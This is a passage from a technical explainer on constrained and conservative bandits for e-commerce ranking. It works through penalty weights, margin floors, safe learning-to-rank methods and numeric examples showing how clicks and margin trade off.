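where $v_j$ is the amount by which a setting breaks constraint $j$. Squaring makes a 10% violation cost 100 times as much as a 1% violation. With a penalty weight $\kappa_j$ of 20,000, even a 1% violation cancels the benefit of a 20% rise in GMV's share.

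The chosen setting then goes live for about three and a half hours. If the results violate a constraint, its $\kappa_j$ rises by 28%, and otherwise it falls by 8%, so about three clean rounds undo the effect of one violation. A language model can also double or halve the penalties and correct the forecasts that link stored data to live results. In one market, Cheng and colleagues report these changes relative to a control group:

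| Round | GMV | Orders | Ad revenue | Advertiser value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −3.6% | 0.0% | +0.7% | +7.9% |
| 3 | −1.5% | +1.7% | −0.8% | −1.0% |
| 4 | +0.2% | +1.7% | −8.7% | −8.1% |
| 5 | +1.9% | +3.8% | −5.8% | −5.6% |
| 6 | +0.9% | +2.7% | −9.4% | −10.8% |
| 7 | +9.2% | +12.5% | +5.7% | −8.9% |

The gains in round 7 come from about 12,000 early-morning impressions, so they may be mostly noise. The fall in advertiser value, a measure of what advertisers get for their money, is more consistent, appearing in five of the six rounds while GMV generally improved. Advertiser value is not among the constraints the paper lists, so this is the usual problem of an omitted objective, even though the system was built to protect several others.

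In a second market, staff picked the only round out of 12 in which GMV and ad revenue had both risen, and froze its settings. In a week-long test of those settings, GMV per user was up 4.15% and ad revenue was up 3.58%, but orders per user were up only 0.17%. The test is better evidence than the single-round results, although the paper gives no confidence intervals and does not report advertiser value for it.

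The successful settings relied mainly on clicks and gave GMV a low weight. In round 2 of the first market, GMV's influence had risen by 18.2% on stored data, but actual GMV fell. Influence measures how strongly a factor affects the ranking, not how much the shop sells, so a minimum share of influence for margin would not guarantee a minimum level of margin.

### Floors relative to an existing ranking

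Conservative bandits have to keep up with a default policy while they learn. *Conservative Bandits* (2016) requires that at every time $t$

$$\sum_{s=1}^{t} r_s\ \ge\ (1-\alpha)\sum_{s=1}^{t} r_{0,s}$$

where $r_{0,s}$ is what the default would have earned. With $\alpha=0.1$, a website could lose at most 10% of its revenue compared with the old version. The bandit tracks the difference between the two sides as a budget and can explore only when it has enough to cover a bad result.

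For example, suppose the default has a click rate of 0.1375 and $\alpha$ is 0.1. Each default impression adds about 0.014 clicks to the budget. A new item might get no clicks, which would use up about 0.124 clicks of the budget, so at first the bandit has to show the default about nine times for each trial of a new item.

In the four-item shop, this constraint protects clicks but not margin. Showing D gets more clicks than equal exposure does, so every impression of D adds to the budget. The constraint therefore becomes easier to meet while margin falls by 79%.

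The shop could instead apply the constraint to margin and keep maximising clicks. With $\alpha=0.1$, the margin floor is 0.078. The best policy shows B 59% of the time and D 41%, which raises clicks by 5.1% and lowers margin by the permitted 10%. This extends the original method, which uses the same reward for the objective and the constraint.

A cumulative floor still allows bad periods. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) notes that a learner can build up a surplus and use it later. After 10,000 impressions of B, the shop would be 417 above its margin floor, enough to cover about 6,900 impressions of D in a row. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) avoids this by requiring every choice to meet the floor. Only A and B would then qualify, and always showing B would lower clicks by 13%.

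The default's margin may be uncertain too. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) extends its method to a default with unknown rewards, and notes that data from the default alone may reveal little about other choices. *Conservative Contextual Combinatorial Cascading Bandit* (2021) compares a low estimate for a new list with a high estimate for the default. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies the floor to the rewards the bandit receives instead of their expected values. Received rewards are closer to what a shop's accounts show, but a floor on them is harder to meet for margin, because most impressions earn nothing.

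### Safe learning to rank

Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke (2020), in *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits*, start from a production ranker and train a new one on its log by inverse propensity scoring. Their Safe Exploration Algorithm replaces the deployed policy only when

$$\mathrm{LCB}(\pi_{\text{new}})\ \ge\ \mathrm{UCB}(\pi_{\text{deployed}})$$

so the lowest plausible reward of the new policy has to reach the highest plausible reward of the old one. With their setting of $\delta=0.05$, a check avoids deploying a worse policy with a probability of at least 90%. This applies to each check separately, so the chance of at least one mistake can be higher over many checks.

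Their ranking setting uses clicks as the reward. With their formula for the bounds, about 8,600 logged equal-exposure impressions would be enough to approve D in the four-item shop. If the shop used margin as the reward, D would almost certainly fail, and B would pass after about 120,000 impressions. But B gets fewer clicks than equal exposure, so this version would protect margin and lower clicks.

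A shop that wants more clicks without losing margin needs a different test. The 68:32 policy can't pass the margin test except by chance, because it earns exactly as much margin as equal exposure. If the shop accepts a margin loss of up to 10%, as in the non-inferiority tests described earlier, the policy would pass after about 750,000 impressions. The shop would then maximise clicks among the policies that pass.

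*BubbleRank* (2018) makes smaller changes. It starts from the production ranking, randomly swaps neighbouring items, and keeps a swap if clicks show that the lower item is more attractive. As Chang Li explains, an item never moves far from its original position during exploration. This limits the harm from a bad trial, but many small steps can still change the ranking completely.

Suppose the four items start in order of margin (A, B, C, D), with the viewing probabilities used earlier. Every swap of neighbours that puts the item with more clicks first looks like an improvement, and after six of them the order is D, C, B, A. Clicks per 10,000 page views rise from 2,860 to 3,480, while margin falls from 2,514 to 1,470. If the shop rejected any swap that lowered margin, the order would not change.

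*Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (Gupta, 2025) defines a new ranking policy as safe if it performs at least as well as the one in production. The first method maximises a lower bound on ranking performance, which matters most when clicks are scarce. Its guarantee fails if users don't click as the model assumes. The second method, proximal ranking policy optimization, removes that assumption and remains safe even when users behave adversarially. Neither guarantee covers margin unless margin is part of the performance measure.

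### Impossible floors, noise and averages

A floor can become impossible to meet. If suppliers' prices rise and every item's margin drops by 45%, A earns 0.0825 per impression and no item reaches the floor of 0.087. The multiplier $\nu$ then keeps rising, and the bandit shows only A, the item with the fewest clicks. With hourly updates and $\eta=1$, $\nu$ would be about 4 after a month. Even after costs returned to normal, the bandit would show A for more than two days before $\nu$ fell far enough for it to switch.

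A cap on the multiplier shortens this delay, and Shopee limits its penalty weights for a similar reason. The shop could also set the floor relative to a hold-out's current margin. The hold-out has the same costs, so the floor would fall to 0.048, which B and A can still meet.

Because the estimates are noisy, a policy that exactly meets the floor on estimated margin will miss it on actual margin about half the time. Suppose the shop has shown B 10,000 times and knows D's margin accurately. The standard error of B's margin is then about 0.011. If B's estimate is too high by that amount, the shop will show B only 61% of the time, and actual margin will be about 8% below the floor.

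Using a 95% lower bound for B's margin is safer but reduces clicks. The shop would have to show B 82% of the time and would get 4.9% fewer clicks than with equal exposure. With a million impressions of B, the same rule gives 0.9% more clicks than equal exposure, close to the best possible gain of 1.4%. A bandit that uses the lower bound may therefore lose clicks for a long time before the floor allows any gain.

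Finally, an average can hide a loss in one category. Suppose a shop's kitchen department sells items A to D, and its garden department sells two items, one with a click rate of 0.10 and a margin of 0.020, and the other with a click rate of 0.14 and a margin of 0.154. Each department has one slot and gets 10,000 impressions. The table compares equal exposure with the best policies under a single floor and under separate floors.

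| | Equal exposure | One floor for total margin | A floor for each department |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen clicks | 1,375 | 1,788 | 1,394 |
| Kitchen margin | 870 | 200 | 870 |
| Garden clicks | 1,200 | 1,400 | 1,400 |
| Garden margin | 870 | 1,540 | 1,540 |
| Total margin | 1,740 | 1,740 | 2,410 |

In the garden department, the same item is best for both clicks and margin, so margin rises without losing clicks. With a single floor on total margin, that gain lets the bandit choose kitchen items that get more clicks but earn less margin. Kitchen margin falls by 77%, but total margin doesn't change and the constraint is still met. Separate floors for each department prevent this. Compared with the single floor, they give the shop 670 more margin and 394 fewer clicks.

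Each extra floor needs its own data. Detecting a loss of the same percentage takes about 100 times as long in a category with 1% of the traffic as in the whole shop, so a shop with many small categories would have to group some of them under a shared floor.
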